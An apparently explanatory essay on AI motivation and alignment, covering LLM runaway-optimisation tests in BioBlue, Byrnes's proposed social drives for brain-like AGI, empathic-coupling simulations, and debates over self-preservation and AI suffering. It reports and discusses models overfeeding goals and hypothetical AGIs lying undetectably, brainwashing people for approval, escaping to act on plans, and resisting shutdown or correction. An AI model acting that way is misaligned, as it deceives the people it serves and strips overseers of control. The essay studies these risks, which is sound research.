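Language models might be expected to do better because they already have a concept of "enough". In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini for numbers. Each model ran 10 trials of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and chose how much to consume.

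Both models usually succeeded when they had one level to keep near a target. With two independent levels, they often managed well for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then began to overfeed one, which finished 227 above the target. In another, its requests for one level rose from 15 units to 20, 25, 30 and 35. With a few interruptions, they reached 325 by step 99, and that level ended 10,978 above its target.

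The models also neglected goals that had diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 units per step to divide between two totals, and from step 11 onwards it gave everything to one of them. By the end the totals were 1,076 and 154. Under the task's formula, the last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 if added to the smaller total. The model was also losing 460 points per step to a penalty for the imbalance. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that an explicit hint to balance the totals helped significantly, but that some runs still failed.

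Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates. They say that some trials succeeded to the end and that failures with a single target were rare, and they offer the raw logs to anyone who wants to count the failures. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would mislead because the failures start at different steps and favour different goals. That is a good reason to show individual runs, but a count of failed runs would avoid the problem and show how common the failures are.

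The results don't show that the models wanted more. Requests that rise by five each time look like the continuation of a number sequence, which language models readily produce. GPT-4o mini also fell into a cycle of 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 when harvesting a renewable resource, which a maximiser would have no reason to do. The abstract of *BioBlue* favours this kind of explanation, suggesting that the models may increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the instructions, but it leaves open why this happens only with several goals. The homeostatic tasks also displayed a positive reward for every unit consumed, alongside much larger penalties, and that reward may have encouraged the models to consume. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask whether hiding the rewards would change the behaviour.

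Long conversations don't always produce runaway behaviour. *Drift No More* (2025) measured how far models strayed from a reference on rewriting tasks and when simulating users. The drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Those tasks didn't involve balancing two quantities, so the results don't contradict BioBlue's, but they suggest that reminders are an easy remedy to try. Both models tested in BioBlue date from 2024, and the February 2026 version of the paper adds no newer ones. There seem to be no independent tests of stronger models.

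Pihlakas's main proposal is to train AIs on homeostatic rewards, whereas BioBlue did no training and tested whether models follow homeostatic instructions. He and Kuriakose suspect that developers make models lopsided by adding up scores for different virtues, so that a high score for helpfulness can make up for a low one for harmlessness. Training with setpoints or diminishing returns would make balance the best strategy. In his December 2025 agenda, Pihlakas reports that he has begun training gridworld agents by imitation, but that even this doesn't yet solve the tasks. A commenter on his January post suggests a simpler experiment, in which a language model is given five quite different tasks at once during training so that it has to learn when to switch between them.

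## Whether social drives and feelings would make AI safer

An AI that keeps all its goals in balance can still be indifferent to people, unless one of those goals concerns them. Byrnes hopes to make AI care about people by adapting human social drives. He now considers this the more promising of his two plans for brain-like AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that a team has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies and cheats without concern for anyone, and that the programmers ask him what reward function to write instead.

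### Sympathy, approval and spite

Byrnes would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A cook who sees a friend enjoying dinner gets Sympathy Reward, and if the friend is also thinking about how well she cooks, she gets Approval Reward. If the dinner makes the friend miserable, or the friend blames her for it, the cook gets a penalty instead. She can come to enjoy just imagining how people she admires would see her, and Byrnes thinks pride grows out of this.

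In people, both drives reverse towards enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave out these reversed drives by having the AGI treat everyone as a friend. He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would be enough for it to stand up to bullies. But he suspects that people sense what others feel partly by briefly simulating it, and that an AGI with no capacity for spite might do this badly. It may therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend copying selected human traits instead of whole minds, since people wage war and favour their own group.

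Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only for people to feel good would try to maximise pleasure. Byrnes suggests that it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. Approval Reward counteracts this by leading people to take pride in following norms and respecting what others want. That pride gives them a reason not to drug others against their will, even if those others would enjoy it.

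### Three feared failures

An AGI with social drives might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that people have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which trigger their social drives. Programmers could build similar detectors with existing techniques and tune them to humans. Animals would then do well only as far as people wanted them to. Byrnes thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, but kindness to animals often requires some, so this protection is weak. Byrnes also raises a harder problem that the detectors don't solve. People often avoid thinking about someone's suffering because it is unpleasant, and an AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive.

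Good conduct might also depend on the fear of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies nobody would detect, so this fear wouldn't restrain it. If it craved admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

Byrnes replies by examining his own motives. He dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest. People can also care how a cartoon character would judge them, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though not automatically.

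This evidence is thin. Byrnes offers introspection and the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. Nobody has ever been in the position of an AI that no one could catch, so human history can't settle the question.

Pride may also need occasional correction from real people. If the AGI keeps learning from their reactions, it may eventually face situations where those reactions no longer match what its programmers meant by honesty. If it stops learning from them, its idea of honesty may drift as it learns new things. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but tentatively prefers to keep the feedback going, as human societies do.

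Finally, sympathy might lead an AGI to change social norms so gradually that no single step violated one. An AGI that wanted universal bliss but also wanted to respect norms could keep shifting them until they permitted the heroin. Byrnes answers that pride needn't be short-sighted, because an AGI that cared about norms could notice where its conduct was leading and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead.

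Byrnes also argues that very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the rest. That doesn't follow, because sympathy might begin to dominate at the same strength at which it begins to matter, or the right strength might change as the AGI becomes more capable. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that the right strength is unknown.

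### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes's answers to the worries about undetected lies and drifting norms depend on the AGI taking pride in the right things. Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he earns their approval by becoming one. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out simply loving wine. He then finds other enthusiasts exciting and starts to admire them, and because he can imagine their approval, he becomes proud of his own expertise.

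Programmers taking the person-first route to an honest AGI would choose someone for it to admire, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. They could control whose approval it wanted but not how it tried to win it. Hugh might praise honest answers on some occasions and pleasing ones on others, so the answers he praised would have only his praise in common. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because how it comes across predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. It would then lie whenever lying was a better way to win his approval.

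In the desire-first route, programmers would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Byrnes thinks these can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth, which is how he explains his own scruples about honesty. He prefers this route because the desire for truth wouldn't start from anyone's approval. He would still have real people praise the AGI's work, since it has to share its insights with them.

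An obvious gap in this route is that someone can love the truth without telling it. Many curious people keep secrets, and a scientist can enjoy discoveries and still fake a result. Byrnes proposes a kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts about one's own interests and thoughts about other people's, but he is still quite uncertain how it works. He also admits that he may like the idea because it resembles his own temperament, and that nobody would propose anything so convoluted without already knowing about humans.

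Byrnes would use such an AGI as an adviser. It would read everything available, work out how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence, and discuss the options with people instead of acting on them. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape to carry out its plan, and if it cared too little, it wouldn't concentrate on what mattered. People might also ignore good advice. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

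### Agents that share a partner's distress

Simulations have tested one small part of this idea, whether an agent that knows another is in distress will help. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (December 2024) based their simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. Only one agent, the Possessor, has food, which it can eat or pass to the other, the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

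Training teaches the Possessor to reduce its "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

- One Possessor knew only its own energy.
- Another could also see the Partner's energy.
- A third could not see the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's drive.
- The last could see the Partner's energy and also shared its drive.

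For the two Possessors with this coupling, the Partner's hunger raised the Possessor's own drive, from about 0.08 to 1.55 when the Possessor's energy was high.

Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could see that its Partner was hungry. With coupling, it learned to share, and both agents lasted much longer. The Possessor that couldn't see its Partner's energy passed food all the time, while the one that could see it passed food more selectively. The pattern was the same in a corridor, where the Possessor had to carry food to its Partner, and in an open field, where an agent could rescue one that had run too low on energy to move.

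In these tests the program gave the Possessor direct access to its Partner's state. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) instead had the Possessor infer that state from an outward "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor, which had access to its own state, learned to infer that state from its own expression, then applied the same method to its Partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with ranges where the expression was presented in two ways.

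| The Possessor's access to its Partner | With training in reading expressions | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner's state | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares the Partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

In this corridor, a Partner that starts at its setpoint and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps. The agents that only observed therefore gave essentially no help.

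Sanyal (2026) reproduced the effect in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* with a much simpler program that doesn't learn. Given a single choice between eating its food and passing it to its partner, the agent passed it only when the weight on its partner's distress was above about 0.91. Passing left the agent with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79 and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when it was given false information about its partner. In a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to rescue its partner when conditions were easy, but when energy ran down faster, it didn't do so at any weight up to 1.

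The main result was close to inevitable. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best choice for a Possessor that cares only about its own energy, and the coupling adds the Partner's hunger to its reward function. The simulations show clearly that knowing about distress is different from caring about it, but they don't explain where caring comes from. Unlike people, the agents also had no way to ignore their partner's distress. Reading expressions worked because both agents expressed the same state in the same way, which a human and an AI would not. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy or consciousness.

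### Does caring require something at stake?

In an earlier and more ambitious paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, and that a machine that regulates its own body might come to care about what it does. They say such a machine would have the "artificial equivalent of feeling", a phrase quoted in *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). Nerdist quotes their conclusion that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", and they don't insist on full inner experience.

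Damasio also co-wrote *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which makes the stronger claim that concern for others can develop out of self-preservation. The paper argues that an agent that can die does best by keeping as many options open as possible. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so helping them is often in its interest. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

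An agent with this motive would want influence over the future for its own sake, which is very close to the danger described in arguments about instrumental convergence. Its reason to help people would also last only while they were useful to it, and a superintelligence might not need them. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the experiments on coupling as support, but in those experiments agents that had to keep themselves alive let their partners starve until the programmers added the coupling. They acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist might resist shutdown, but reply that a powerful AI with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They test neither suggestion.

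Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks that copying the brain's reward functions, as Byrnes proposes, is only half of what real motivation requires. He argues that a living thing's thinking can't be separated from the processes that keep it alive. In his view, ordinary digital programs lack this connection, so they don't truly want anything, and their tendency to exploit their reward functions is a symptom of that lack. He grants that an AI with real motives might be self-interested, but replies that teaching values makes sense only for something able to value, and that an agent's sense of self can extend beyond its own survival.

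Even if Kiefer is right about what caring is, an AI could do great harm without it. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face may have lacked real desires, but that didn't make the attack less harmful. Having something at stake doesn't make an agent kind either, as human history shows. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise calls a stake in one's own continued operation a condition for having emotions of one's own, "not a solution to alignment".

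Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from similar biology and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. Organisms evolved drives because they must constantly maintain themselves. Language models don't have to, so he thinks they have no motive to dominate anyone and no capacity to suffer. On this view, giving an AI drives would create new dangers. But an agent can want to survive without a drive for survival, as when a novelist wants to live long enough to finish a book. Heylighen replies that no real machine could compute the consequences of its actions well enough for instrumental convergence to arise. That standard seems too demanding, since an AI needn't calculate everything to see that it can't finish a task if it is switched off.

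Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that designers could predict what an AI would come to want from its drives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they note that evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, which led them to energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Heylighen recounts an older example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI that measures happiness by counting smiles fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. An agent that, like Yoshida and Man's, learned about feelings only from expressions would be vulnerable to this failure. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward depends on what the AGI believes someone feels, so smiley faces shouldn't satisfy it. The AGI might still prefer to replace people with beings that are easier to please.

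If Carlsmith is right that alien motives can be safe, building social drives into AI would be unnecessary. Byrnes objects that an AGI that wanted only to please its user in the short term would give convincing answers instead of correct ones. He adds that an AGI that wanted the user's eventual approval would have a reason to brainwash people. This is a good objection to rewarding approval alone, but it doesn't rule out other inhuman motives. Byrnes's main complaint about those is that he doesn't know how to install them.

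### An AI that might suffer

To use Sympathy Reward, programmers would have to identify the AGI's concepts of human emotions. They could give it human-like emotions, so that it learns what sadness is partly from feeling sad itself. Or they could let it watch people, for example on YouTube, and then search its world model for the concepts it has formed. Byrnes leans towards the second option, which might not require the AGI to feel anything. But he doesn't know whether his favoured route to honesty, the desire-first one, works only in an AGI with human-like emotions. If so, an AGI made honest this way might also be able to suffer.

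How serious this would be depends on whether such emotions would be conscious. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent that constantly estimates which of its needs is most pressing and how likely its plan is to satisfy that need. It argues that there must be something it is like to be such a system, although the agent resembles programs that learn to play computer games in many ways. That is a large conclusion to draw from a description of what a program computes. But if it is correct, some of the homeostatic agents that researchers routinely let starve may already have feelings.

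In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, partly because software is easy to copy, so a single mistake could multiply suffering enormously. His moratorium would rule out building an AGI with human-like emotions if there were a real chance that it would feel them. Byrnes's scenario assumes that attempts to stop AGI have already failed. Developers would then have to weigh the AGI's possible suffering against the danger of an AGI that cares about nobody.

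Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, believes that AIs are not conscious and argues that teaching models that their welfare matters will make them hard to control. This could happen even if the models felt nothing, since a model that acts to protect its supposed interests may resist correction. But if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, his remedy of training AIs to disregard their own welfare would hide the evidence, because the AIs would be less likely to report suffering.
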